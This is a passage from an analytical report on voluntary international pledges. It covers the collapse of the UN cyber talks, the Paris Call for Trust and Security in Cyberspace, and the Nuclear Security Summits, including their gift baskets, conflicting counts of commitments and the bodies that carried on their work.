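Since 2004, the UN has discussed how states should behave in cyberspace, at first through small groups of governmental experts. These groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, and the 2015 report set out voluntary norms for states. The next group, which had 25 members, ended in June 2017 without a consensus.

Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) blames the collapse of the talks on a small number of states, including Cuba and reportedly Russia and China. They rejected passages on self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act). According to The Cipher Brief, Russia and China feared that the United States would use such passages to justify retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* describes two explanations for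 the collapse. One is that the experts had settled about 95% of the text before Cuba refused at the last moment. The other is that China, Russia and the United States saw conflict in cyberspace so differently that the talks were bound to fail.

The group met in private, and companies had no seat in it, although they own most of the infrastructure concerned. Some companies began writing their own norms. In April 2018 Microsoft launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry agreement to protect customers better against cyberattacks. *Avoiding A World War Web* (Laudrain, 2018) cites a Le Monde report that Microsoft then asked the French government to support the accord. French officials thought it too narrow and too focused on industry, and drafted a broader text after consulting other governments, companies and NGOs.

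President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. It contains nine principles, such as defending elections against interference, keeping digital products secure throughout their life and stopping companies from "hacking back" at their attackers. Outside experts contributed some of the content. In *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert body, identifies six norms in the text that it had proposed.

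Signing the Paris Call required little. A government, company or association filled in an online form. The French government's *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018), a set of questions and answers, said that France did not want a "complex system or bureaucracy" to monitor what followed. Supporters would instead meet a year later to take stock. Signatories did not have to agree with the whole text. Access Now (2018), a digital rights group, signed but listed the parts it did not support.

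The low threshold for joining attracted many supporters. The call had 370 at its launch, including 51 governments, according to Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018). By November 2021 it had the support of 81 states, 36 local and other public authorities, 390 civil society organisations and 706 companies.

In early 2021 several of the most important states had still not joined the Paris Call: the United States, Russia, China and India (Lété, 2021, *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*). The Chinese company Huawei had signed, however, and the Russian company Kaspersky was also a supporter. The United States joined in November 2021, after the Trump administration had declined to. The European Union joined at the same time; all its member states had already signed. The White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives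 on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) described the call as a "voluntary commitment".

Company signatures meant most for the principle on product security, because firms can keep repairing old software themselves, while governments can only encourage or require them to. Lété pointed out that companies are also often the first to respond to an attack, so their data can help identify the attacker. When the United States joined, the State Department urged companies to take their commitment to product security seriously, as SC Media's *What role should private industry play in shaping global cyber norms* reports, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

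The call was more cautious about governments. It condemned malicious cyber activities in peacetime in general terms, but Laudrain observed that it left out espionage and offensive operations led by states. France probably needed that omission to attract governments with very different views. The omission also let signatories continue most of their secret operations without clearly breaking their commitments.

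### Looking for the call's effects

UN talks recovered after 2018. The General Assembly set up a working group open to all states alongside a new expert group, and the working group produced a final report in March 2021. This recovery is weak evidence that the call helped, because the talks had recovered before without it. The first expert group failed to produce a report in 2005, and a later one succeeded in 2010. *Turning down the heat on cyber norms*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, uses this history to argue that commentators made too much of the similar failure in 2017.

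Similar wording is weak evidence too. The call reaffirmed norms that states had developed at the UN, so when a later UN document repeats one of them, the wording is more likely to come from the UN's own 2015 report than from the call.

A French proposal for a permanent UN programme on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace is a slightly better case. Forty countries endorsed it in October 2020, and the United States and Russia soon put forward competing resolutions. In 2025 UN members adopted part of the French idea when they agreed to create a permanent forum. But France was behind both the proposal and the call, and its diplomats could have promoted a permanent forum without the signatures of 706 companies.

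Effects on state behaviour are even harder to establish. Lété found no mechanism for encouraging signatories to observe the principles or for tracking whether they did. Macron had suggested that the UN's Internet Governance Forum do the monitoring. The contrast with landmines is partly practical, because researchers can document a mine's victims and fragments, whereas governments rarely admit to cyber operations and victims may keep quiet about them.

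American membership is the clearest sign that acceptance of the call spread. But the United States joined after a change of president and had long supported similar norms at the UN, so signing may have changed US policy little. The call shows that a government can quickly assemble a large and varied group behind a voluntary text, but there is little evidence that the text changed anyone's behaviour.

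### Who makes the norm?

Supporters of multi-stakeholder diplomacy say that non-state actors now make norms alongside governments. Laudrain wrote that states "can no longer forge new norms on their own" in cyberspace. The landmine campaign supports this view better than the 2018 call does. Campaigners were asking for a ban before Canada organised anything, and some of the treaty's provisions can be traced to proposals from the ICRC and the ICBL.

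The opposing view is that states keep control of decisions and invite everyone else for legitimacy. That matches what Natorski found in AI diplomacy, and it fits the landmine and cyber cases well. Canada set the deadline for the mine ban, Austria wrote the draft and governments cast the votes. As *The Ottawa Process* puts it, "Governments pick and choose their campaigns". In the cyber case, France turned down Microsoft's text and wrote its own.

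In its questions and answers on the 2018 call, the French government insisted that states must remain "at the forefront" of international peace and security, and predicted that the call would strengthen the legitimacy of those who endorsed it. This legitimacy was easy to obtain, since signing required only a form. France gained a long list of supporters, and companies that signed gained a reputation for responsibility whether or not they changed their products.

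Other critics think companies had too much influence. Schneier and Wheeler (2022), in *When Corporate Interests and International Cyber Agreements Collide*, objected that Microsoft co-chaired the call's working group on international norms and Kaspersky co-chaired another. They likened this to putting defence contractors in charge of nuclear arms talks. The comparison goes too far, because the working groups could not bind any government, but the concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable. If officials leave the details of a product security norm to the firms that make the products, they may get a norm the firms already meet. Schneier and Wheeler also did not want governments to set technical standards alone. They considered the UN's telecommunications agency slow and ineffective because governments run it.

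Natorski's account is right that governments take the final decision, but other participants can still matter. Somebody has to devise and defend the options that governments choose between, such as a total or a partial ban, and in 1997 campaigners and the ICRC did much of that work. A more useful test is whether the outcome would have been different without them. The mine ban very probably would have been different, at least in the treaty's definition and its provisions for survivors. Companies and experts clearly affected the text of the 2018 cyber call, but any effect on conduct is unproven.

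What campaigners and companies can achieve depends partly on whose conduct the norm concerns. Campaigners who want to change what armies do need governments to adopt their rule, and governments can later abandon it, as five did with the ban on landmines. Companies can follow a norm about their own products without waiting for a treaty, which is partly why AI summits have sought pledges from developers. Those pledges especially need outside monitoring because the companies write them for themselves.

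The nuclear industry and NGOs held meetings alongside the Nuclear Security Summits, and civil society groups have attended the AI summits. The best way to judge their influence is to trace a particular proposal from its source to the final text, and then check whether anyone acted on it.

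## How the Nuclear Security Summits produced pledges

In a speech in Prague on 5 April 2009, Barack Obama announced an effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years" and said the United States would host a summit on the subject within a year. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, credits the four-year goal to two researchers outside government, Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, who had proposed it in 2006. In April 2010 leaders and senior officials from 47 countries met in Washington and endorsed the goal.

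The summits dealt mainly with highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Terrorists could build a crude bomb from either, but producing these materials takes a large and expensive plant, so the surest way to prevent such a bomb is to prevent theft. Much of the concern was about civilian sites, because research reactors that ran on HEU had spread during the Cold War to universities and laboratories in dozens of countries, and many were poorly guarded.

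### Why leaders had to come

Engineers already knew how to convert a reactor to low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb, ship the old fuel to a safer country and improve guarding at the sites that remained. By the end of 2008, American programmes had converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries and removed nearly two tonnes of material. But Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for all four summits, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that governments lacked the political will to take hard and often expensive decisions.

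These decisions were difficult because the people responsible for them gained little from acting. Reactor operators had to give up a fuel they knew, and finance ministries had to pay for guards against an attack that might never come. A president or prime minister could overrule both. Tobey, a former official in the US nuclear security programmes, writes that many reactor conversions and removals were awaiting final approval in 2010, mainly for bureaucratic reasons. A summit gave officials a deadline for approving them. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, told Tobey that their main value was to create "an action forcing event", because leaders wanted achievements to display. Preparing the leaders also spread knowledge within governments, because ministers were expected to know at least as much as the prime minister.

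Obama's popularity helped attract foreign leaders to the summits, because they wanted to be seen with him. In 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed, confidence in the American president rose by an average of more than 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009.

Nuclear security was an unusually narrow subject for heads of government, and most of them knew little about it. The narrow scope kept out the bitter disputes over disarmament and nuclear energy, which had their own forums, and made clear what kind of announcement a leader should bring. Ten-minute speeches from every delegation would have taken about eight hours, so officials had to settle most of the substance beforehand. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, who attended all four summits with four different Belgian leaders, said that the drive faded as the meetings became familiar.

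### Sherpas, embassies and house gifts

The sherpas spent many of their meetings on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating. Their deputies, the "sous-sherpas", negotiated the communiqué and worked on what each country would pledge.

The communiqué needed everyone's agreement, which weakened its wording, as consensus usually does. Cann (2012), in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, found the 2010 work plan hard to track because it was full of qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible".

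A house gift was a voluntary pledge that a country could bring to a summit without any other country's agreement. House gifts were separate pledges, like those in the five-state example, and they suited nuclear security, where a country can safely act before its rivals do.

House gifts were voluntary, but few governments thought of them unprompted. Holgate writes that many followed extensive approaches by American embassies and calls from senior officials, who offered technical help or simply encouragement. Some pledges also came with foreign funding. Canada contributed C$5 million towards converting a Mexican reactor and removing its fuel. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its HEU by the next summit, and did so in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Cann reports that the United States expected to spend more than $60 million on the removal, reactor conversions and a new research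 facility. One of the cleared sites was in Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia seized two years later.

### Progress reports and gift baskets

Leaders who made a promise in 2010 could expect to meet the same peers in 2012. Organisers wanted to make use of this, so they proposed a standard table in which every country would report what it had done. Several governments resisted at a sherpa meeting in Buenos Aires in November 2010. The sherpas dropped the idea, and each country wrote its own report. Cann objected that a country could then describe its strengths and leave out its weaknesses.

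The reports were still a change for many governments, which had treated secrecy as part of security and said little in public beyond submissions to a UN committee or a paragraph in a speech at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016), more than 90% of participants submitted reports in 2012 and 2014, often several pages long. No official body checked these reports, whereas the similar system of national pledges that governments adopted at the Paris climate conference in 2015 included detailed rules for monitoring and reporting.

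At the 2012 Seoul summit, groups of countries began to make joint pledges, known as gift baskets, that went beyond the communiqué. Any participant could draft one and look for partners. The smallest had three signatories and the largest 35. Egel (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, saw this as a practical way to avoid limiting pledges to what every country would accept, but wondered whether it would produce lasting effort or mainly speed up easy tasks.

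The most ambitious "gift basket", as the summits' joint pledges were called, came in 2014 from the three countries that had hosted summits. Its 35 signatories promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, which are otherwise voluntary, and to invite periodic reviews by foreign experts. The American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, called the result "the closest thing we have to international standards". That October the IAEA issued the pledge as an information circular, which states can use to announce a shared commitment, so that countries outside the summits could join. China and India signed in 2016, but Russia and Pakistan did not.

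Other baskets were much vaguer. In an earlier report, also called *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015) reviewed 15 baskets and found that those with clear deliverables did better. Japan and four partners, for example, promised to work on the security of nuclear transport, then set up a working group, ran an exercise and reported the results. Clear targets also make failures easier to see. European producers of medical isotopes were due to stop using HEU by 2015, but by that March they expected to need until at least 2017. Bunn (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, complained that many of the 18 baskets at the last summit had few specifics or deadlines.

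Gift baskets also let less motivated countries opt out, as Cann and colleagues observed. By early 2016 China and India, both nuclear-armed, had signed none.

### Industry and expert meetings

Nuclear companies and non-governmental experts held their own summits alongside the leaders' meetings. The industry summits drew companies from about 35 countries. Private firms hold much of the world's nuclear and radioactive material and run many large facilities, so governments often depended on them to carry out pledges. At the 2016 industry summit, participants pledged to secure all such material to at least IAEA standards.

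The experts supplied ideas and publicity. Joyce Connery, who helped manage the 2010 summit, said that non-governmental organisations could write reference material, persuade Congress to provide more money and say things the government could not. In 2016 two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, pledged grants of up to $25 million for work on nuclear security.

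Bunn and Wier's goal of securing vulnerable nuclear material within four years went from a research report into a presidential speech and then into the 2010 communiqué. Governments may have been able to agree on it because each could decide whether its own material was "vulnerable". In 2014 they declared the goal a success, though by then the claim covered only civilian programmes.

The other idea was that a leader's responsibility for nuclear security cannot be delegated. Sherpas and academics discussed it at meetings hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation. US officials adopted the principle and tried to write it into the 2016 communiqué. Tobey reports that negotiations with other governments reduced the wording to "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

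### Japan's half-tonne

One of the largest pledges concerned the Fast Critical Assembly, a research reactor at Tokai, north of Tokyo. It opened in 1967 for experiments on fast reactor cores, which scientists then believed required HEU and plutonium. The site held 331 kg of plutonium and 214.5 kg of weapons-grade HEU. *Japanese Nuclear Material Arrives in the United States* (Roth, 2016) called it one of the world's most attractive targets for nuclear thieves.

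Part of the deal was in place before the summit. An agreement to remove the plutonium became public in January 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States and Japan to remove plutonium and HEU from Fast Critical Assembly* (2014). At the summit in The Hague on 24 March, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and Obama pledged to "remove and dispose" of all the HEU as well as the plutonium (The White House, 2014).

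The next summit served as a deadline. Two armed British ships set out for Japan in January 2016. The campaign group Savannah River Site Watch described intense pressure to finish before the leaders met in Washington. The Panel recorded in *Plutonium from Japan is shipped to the United States* (2016) that the *Pacific Egret* left Japan with the plutonium on 22 March, nine days before the summit opened. At the summit, Abe and Obama announced that the removal was complete. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *US-Japan Joint Statement on Nuclear Security Cooperation* described this as "well ahead of schedule". The ships reached the United States in June (The Japan Times, 2016).

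The pledge covered disposing of the plutonium as well as removing it. The plutonium went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, whose governor, Nikki Haley, protested that the state would not become a permanent dumping ground. American officials planned to dilute it over several years and store it underground in New Mexico. Roth noted that in August 2016 some people still questioned whether that was feasible.

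Giving up the material was less of a sacrifice for Japan than it once would have been. The White House's *Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2016) explained that newer technology would let the reactor continue, and even expand, its research without either fuel, and the two countries had begun joint projects to help. Japan also kept 10.8 tonnes of separated plutonium and 1.8 tonnes of HEU, having shipped out about 3% of its plutonium and 11% of its HEU. The shipment still eliminated a dangerous source of nuclear material. At the 2016 summit, Japan also pledged to convert a reactor at Kyoto University and then send its HEU to the United States.

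The summits probably sped up the removal and may have helped add the HEU to the deal. But the two governments were already negotiating over the plutonium, and might have agreed to remove it without the summits.

### Counting the pledges

The summits' supporters often cite a total of 935 commitments. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018) reached this figure in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, working mainly from the progress reports of the 53 participating states. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* gives a much lower figure of just over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and nearly 90 more in 2016.

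| Source | What it counts | Total | Share fulfilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cann | National pledges from 2010, including 12 by the United States | About 70 | About 80% by February 2012 |
| Cann and colleagues | House gifts from 2010 | 60 | Over 90% by the Seoul summit in March 2012 |
| The White House | National commitments at the first three summits | Over 260 | Over three-quarters by 2016 |
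| Tobey | National commitments at all four summits | Nearly 300 | Not given |
| Kutchesfahani and colleagues | Commitments by 53 states across all four summits | Over 935 | Not given |

The totals of 350 and 935 differ mostly because they count different things. A chart in the 2018 report also shows more than 70 national commitments at the 2010 summit and more than 100 at each of the others. Those add up to about 370, close to the White House's total. The larger number probably comes from the report's country profiles, which list actions that states reported as well as promises they made. Japan's profile, for example, has one entry for removing half a tonne of weapons-usable material and another for hosting a workshop in 2013.

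New pledges are hard to count. The White House counted nearly 90 for the 2016 summit, while Tobey counted about 12. Tobey warned that it is sometimes difficult to tell a new commitment from work already under way.

A completion rate also depends on what governments chose to promise. The United States and Russia pledged in 2010 to sign a protocol on disposing of plutonium, and fulfilled the pledge by signing it at the summit, though each still had at least 34 tonnes to dispose of. The only 2010 pledge on which Cann found no sign of progress was Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" a training centre. The difference between Cann's 80% and the later 90% may come partly from pledges completed in the last weeks before Seoul, such as Ukraine's, and partly from the different lists.

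Counts of gift baskets differ for similar reasons. There were 13 in 2012 and 14 in 2014. *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth 2016) lists 18 for 2016, plus nine other joint statements. That makes 45 baskets across the three summits, or 54 documents with the joint statements included. The chart in the 2018 report adds up to only 39, apparently because it includes fewer of the 2016 texts. These totals all count some subjects more than once, because eight of the 14 baskets in 2014 updated earlier ones.

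### Countries cleared of material

Removing all weapons-usable material from a country is the clearest result a summit could claim, because nothing remains there to steal. But sources differ on how many countries were cleared. Cann and colleagues count 12, Tobey counts 13 plus Taiwan, the White House counts 14 plus Taiwan, and Malin and Roth count 18.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about when to start counting. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries cleared of HEU between December 2010 (Serbia) and August 2017 (Ghana). Eleven had been cleared by the time of the last summit, and a later cut-off adds Indonesia, Poland and Ghana. Chile is not on the list because it gave up its last HEU in March 2010, a month before the first summit. The White House could include Chile because it measured progress from the Prague speech in 2009. No choice of dates clearly produces all four totals,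 so the sources may also differ over what counts as cleared.

Supporters also point out that more than 50 countries once held weapons-usable material and only 22 did by 2018, though most of that decline came before the summits. Cann and colleagues list 32 holders in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015.

| Period | Number of holders | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | More than 50 to 32 | At least 19 |
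| 2010 to the end of 2015 | 32 to 24 | 8 |
| 2016 to mid-2018 | 24 to 22 | 2 |

Therefore, at most ten of the 29 or more countries that stopped holding such material, or about a third, did so from 2010 onwards. Eight countries in six years is still a respectable pace, especially if the easier cases had already been dealt with.

### The amended treaty

The summits also promoted binding law. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered civilian material only while it was moving between countries. In 2005 its parties agreed on an amendment extending it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. The amendment got the roughly 100 ratifications it needed just before the 2016 summit and took effect on 8 May.

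Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a fivefold increase in ratifications between 2009 and 2016. By their own figures, 34 states had already ratified by the end of March 2010, so the increase from the first summit was closer to threefold. The United States was urging others to ratify but had not done so itself by early 2012, because Congress had not passed the necessary legislation.

The treaty requires countries to set rules for nuclear security but, as Bunn has pointed out, contains no specific standard for how secure nuclear material should be. It also has no verification system.

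Ratification does allow a rough comparison between countries that attended the summits and those that did not. The 2018 report gives the numbers for each group. In the percentages below, the comparison group is the other 140 UN members.

| Group | Ratified before April 2010 | Ratified between April 2010 and mid-2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53 summit participants | 18 (34%) | 30 of the remaining 35 (86%) |
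| 140 other countries | 16 (11%) | 52 of the remaining 124 (42%) |

After the summits began, participants were about twice as likely as other countries to ratify the treaty. But they had been three times as likely to ratify before, probably because most of them had nuclear material or a nuclear industry and so had more reason to care. Ratification also accelerated among countries that never attended, from between three and four a year to about six. The summits may have caused some of that increase, since the communiqués called on every country to join, and the IAEA was promoting the treaty too. But ratifications might have risen anyway as governments finished the slow work of changing their laws, and the figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

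This is a simple tally, and a proper statistical test would have to account for differences in wealth, nuclear industry and ties to the United States. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, published two years after the last meeting, said that little work had drawn broader lessons from the summits' design.

### How much was due to the summits?

States had already carried out some of the pledges they made at the summits. The 2010 list included Britain's ratification of a nuclear terrorism treaty in September 2009 and Chile's removal of 18 kg of HEU. Other pledges drew on programmes that were years old. Reactor conversions slowed from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the following five, although more reactors closed and some of the remaining ones were technically hard to convert. In early 2016 Obama proposed cutting American spending on international nuclear security by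 24%. His administration defended the cut, saying that many projects were finished and that work in Russia had ended.

Attendance was not essential either. Four of the 11 countries that removed all their HEU between the first summit and the last (Serbia, Austria, Jamaica and Uzbekistan) never attended a summit.

Most of the people doing the counting wanted the summits to succeed. Holgate ran them and wrote an essay for the 2018 report. Organisations that campaign for stronger nuclear security produced that report and its predecessors, with money from the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. The researchers relied largely on what governments said about themselves, and sent drafts to embassies for comment. This makes the softer entries, such as improved training or a stronger "security culture", less reliable, but it doesn't make the figures false, and shipments of uranium are hard to invent.

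The timing of the removals is the best evidence that the summits mattered. Mexico and Ukraine both finished removing their HEU in March 2012, as leaders gathered in Seoul. Argentina was cleared of HEU in April 2016, and Japan's plutonium left port days before the final summit. Three of the 11 clearances fell in the month of a summit, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Governments may have hurried to meet the date, or held back an announcement for a week or two. Either way, officials were working to the summit calendar, as Samore had intended. It is much harder to say how many of the removals would otherwise have happened a few years later, or never.

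The summits' practical work never covered most of the world's weapons-usable material. Tobey cites estimates of 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium, about 83% of it in military hands. The 2010 communiqué said that states must secure all nuclear material, including what is in weapons, but nearly all the practical pledges concerned civilian stocks. The roughly three tonnes that countries moved to safer storage during the summit years amount to about 1% of the civilian total. Weight is a poor measure of the risk, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building, and the removals emptied many such buildings. But the summits had little influence over the governments with the largest stocks, and Russia, which had the most, did not attend the last one.

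## What survived after the Nuclear Security Summits ended

Russia boycotted the last summit, in 2016. Its foreign ministry accused the organisers of suppressing dissent and interfering in the work of international bodies, and said the meetings' political agenda "has been exhausted". Tobey thought the disputes over Ukraine and Syria, and Vladimir Putin's poor relations with Obama, probably mattered too. Obama's popularity had drawn leaders to the first summit, but in Tobey's view it had become a liability by the last.

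The organisers tried to hand over the summits' work in four ways: action plans for five international bodies, a standing group of senior officials, ministerial conferences at the IAEA, and information circulars through which any country could adopt a gift basket. All four relied at least partly on governments that had never attended a summit.

### Five action plans

Besides the IAEA, the UN and INTERPOL, the plans covered the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership. The Global Initiative, which the United States and Russia chaired jointly, ran training and exercises for its 89 member countries. The Global Partnership, which the G8 founded in 2002, pays for work to secure or destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and materials.

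Tobey counted 137 commitments in the five plans. The summit countries were only some of the members of the organizations the plans covered and could not give them orders, so they promised to support certain activities as members. Nearly four years later, Roth and Bunn's *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* compared those promises with what had happened.

| Body | What the summit countries wanted | What had happened by early 2020 |
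| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | A stronger central role, reliable funding, regular ministerial meetings | Nuclear security spending fell from €38 million in 2016–17 to €24 million in 2018–19 |
| UN | More parties to the nuclear terrorism treaty, and better use of a 2004 Security Council resolution that obliges states to secure nuclear material | Twelve more states joined the treaty; a review of the resolution added no nuclear security work |
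| INTERPOL | More police training, information sharing and money | Training and information sharing grew; an online course remained unfinished |
| Global Initiative | More exercises in detecting smuggled material, tracing it and responding to attacks | Work continued, with no public evidence of better security at nuclear sites |
| Global Partnership | A rapid funding scheme, more members and more attention from G7 leaders | Donors planned projects worth tens of millions of dollars, but none of the three changes happened |

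Roth and Bunn concluded that the plans had produced little new action. Most of the activities were already planned or under way in 2016, and several points in the IAEA plan only committed governments to "advocate" that the agency continue its existing work. INTERPOL came closest to carrying out its plan, which reflected what the organisation already hoped to do. The plan was therefore useful to INTERPOL's staff, but the organisation might have done much of the same work without it.

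Holgate (2025) reports in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the Global Partnership later shifted its focus to chemical and biological threats. The Global Initiative suspended its work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. In 2018, CSIS had recommended the initiative's joint leadership as a way to avoid the impression of an American project. Joint leadership kept Russia involved after it left the summits, but it also made the initiative dependent on two governments whose relations were worsening.

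### Officials without their leaders

On the last day of the 2016 summit, 39 governments, INTERPOL and the UN created the Nuclear Security Contact Group. Under the Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016), senior officials would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference. They would assess progress on the summit pledges, watch for new problems and keep in touch with industry and outside experts. They could also recommend another summit. Any country that shared the group's goals could join.

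Tobey thought the group might prove one of the summits' most important lasting achievements if senior American diplomats kept paying attention to it. Roth and Bunn judged it "perhaps the most functional and focused" forum left, but found it slow without the summits' deadlines and access to leaders. They suggested sending deputy ministers once a year. Neakrase (2026) writes in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* that the group struggled to keep senior officials involved and went dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic.

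The Contact Group kept the sherpas' network together, but officials preparing for a yearly meeting with other officials had much less leverage over reluctant ministries than sherpas had when preparing for a summit of national leaders.

The IAEA's first ministerial conference on nuclear security, in 2013, drew representatives of 125 countries, including 34 ministers, and adopted a declaration by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. At the second, in December 2016, ministers gave five-minute speeches and did not discuss them. Roth and Bunn considered its declaration weaker than 2013's. CSIS attributes this to states that had not attended the summits and refused to build on the summits' conclusions in a wider forum.

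Ministerial attendance at the IAEA's nuclear security conference rose in 2020 and fell in May 2024, although the 2024 conference drew over 2,000 participants from 142 countries, according to the IAEA's *Securing Our Future*. Davenport (2024) reports in *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* that an objection from Iran stopped the 2024 conference from adopting a declaration. It was the first of these conferences to end without one.

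According to the IAEA's *ICONS 2024 Co-Presidents' Report*, the two co-presidents, from Australia and Kazakhstan, issued their own statement and asked governments to support it. More than 70 countries did. At least 25 governments also endorsed each of two new joint statements linking nuclear security with nuclear energy. The forum was open to every IAEA member, and the co-presidents' statement had more supporters than any summit had participants. But the statement was easy to support. The IAEA's *Statement by the Co-Presidents of the International Conference on Nuclear Security 2024* (2024) begins by reaffirming that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, which few governments would dispute.

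### The guest list

American officials first planned a summit of 20 to 25 countries. So many others wanted to come that 47 attended in 2010, and the later summits had more than 50. Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania missed the first summit but were invited to the second. Bulgaria wanted to attend but was never invited.

*The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) draws on interviews with organisers and diplomats about the summits' consequences. Some uninvited governments resented being asked to follow decisions they had no part in making, which made the summits an awkward subject in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the agency, told a meeting of NGOs in 2016 that nobody could mention the summits there because an uninvited delegation would object. Several states kept references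 to the summits out of IAEA statements even when others agreed with the substance.

Diplomats adapted by leaving the summits out of their proposals. When Norway held a conference on minimising HEU in 2018, its foreign minister assured potential participants that attending would not commit them to the principles of the related circular, even though Norway had written the circular and wanted more countries to join it.

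Matchett also compared how members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, responded to the summits. Members that attended, such as Egypt and Brazil, avoided strong criticism, while uninvited members were the leading critics. An invitation may have softened some governments' views, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Iran and Cuba, two of the most vocal critics, had long-standing disputes with the United States and might have criticized the summits even if they had been invited.

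Gary Samore told Matchett that the organisers kept the list short because they wanted "the countries that really count", as few states have material a terrorist could use. He called large multilateral meetings "a less efficient way to do business", and officials feared that some governments would obstruct the talks or bring in unrelated subjects. Holgate writes that Obama wanted a group with enough at stake for a real discussion, which meant working outside existing bodies. The invited countries held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable HEU and plutonium, so the list was nearly complete if countries are weighted by how much material they held, as in the weighted version of the five-state example.

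The 2024 conference also supports their case, because a country that had not been invited to the summits blocked a declaration that many others were ready to adopt. Even among invited countries, arguments over disarmament delayed agreement on the 2012 communiqué until the last days before the summit.

Matchett replies that the most useful results, such as the gift baskets, never needed consensus, so inviting a few more countries could have done little damage. Holgate estimated that only about ten more would have come if every country had been invited. Leaving out Iran may have made the talks easier, but leaving out Portugal or Bulgaria had no obvious benefit.

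The organisers' argument is stronger for the communiqué than for the gift baskets. They could have kept the leaders' meeting small and let any government help draft a basket from 2012 onwards, but uninvited governments could join only after others had settled the text. Open drafting would not have satisfied Iran or Cuba, but it would have weakened the complaint that a select group was writing rules for everyone else.

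### Who joined the circulars

Eleven texts from the summits became IAEA information circulars. The broadest was the 2014 pledge to meet the agency's recommendations, *Strengthening of Nuclear Security Implementation*. Another, the *Statement of Principles of the Nuclear Security Contact Group*, let countries join that group. Others were joint statements on practical problems, such as *Mitigating Insider Threats*, *Transport Security of Nuclear Materials* (2017) and *Certified Training for Nuclear Security Management*. The texts on *High Activity Sealed Radioactive Sources*, *Minimising and Eliminating the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* and *Countering Nuclear Smuggling* were also open to every government.

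Matchett wrote in a 2018 article for CSIS that only states that had attended the summits had signed the circulars, but wrote in an October 2018 article that uninvited states had signed one of the three main ones. The IAEA's records support the October account for that date and show that a few more uninvited states joined afterwards. The only other later subscribers in the records are China, India and Jordan, which Tobey lists as having joined the 2014 pledge by 2016.

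| Circular | Later subscribers invited to the summits | Later subscribers never invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security implementation | China, India, Jordan, Switzerland | None |
| Contact Group | Malaysia, Pakistan, Philippines | Colombia, Luxembourg, Qatar, Slovenia |
| Certified training | Malaysia, Romania | None |
| Insider threats | France, Lithuania, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland, Ukraine | Paraguay, Slovakia, Slovenia |
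| Transport security | Malaysia, Romania | None |
| Radioactive sources | Malaysia | Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| HEU minimisation | Malaysia | Luxembourg |
| Nuclear smuggling | None | Slovenia |

Colombia, Luxembourg and Slovenia had all joined the Contact Group by May 2017, so the CSIS article was wrong unless it excluded the Contact Group circular. Matchett's October article went out of date two weeks later, on 19 October, when the IAEA published *Communication dated 19 April 2018 received from the Permanent Representation of Luxembourg* (2018), which announced that Luxembourg was joining the circulars on HEU and radioactive sources.

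Very few uninvited states joined. The table lists six, out of about 140, and Slovenia and Luxembourg account for seven of their eleven signatures. Summit countries were much more likely to join the circular on insider threats (employees who might steal material or help thieves), even after its launch. The first 27 signatories were all summit countries. Six of the remaining 26 summit countries (23%) joined later, compared with three uninvited countries (about 2%).

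Some of this gap reflects a lack of relevance rather than resentment. Most uninvited countries have no HEU and few nuclear facilities, so several of the circulars hardly concerned them. But hospitals and industry use radioactive sources almost everywhere, and only two uninvited countries joined the circular on those sources. Dozens of uninvited countries ratified the amended treaty on nuclear material after the summits began, so they were not rejecting nuclear security commitments in general. The treaty had the advantage of coming from a negotiation among all its parties. Officials promoting the 2014 pledge, which had the most active recruitment drive, reported that some countries hesitated because it came from a summit.

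### A decade of falling attention

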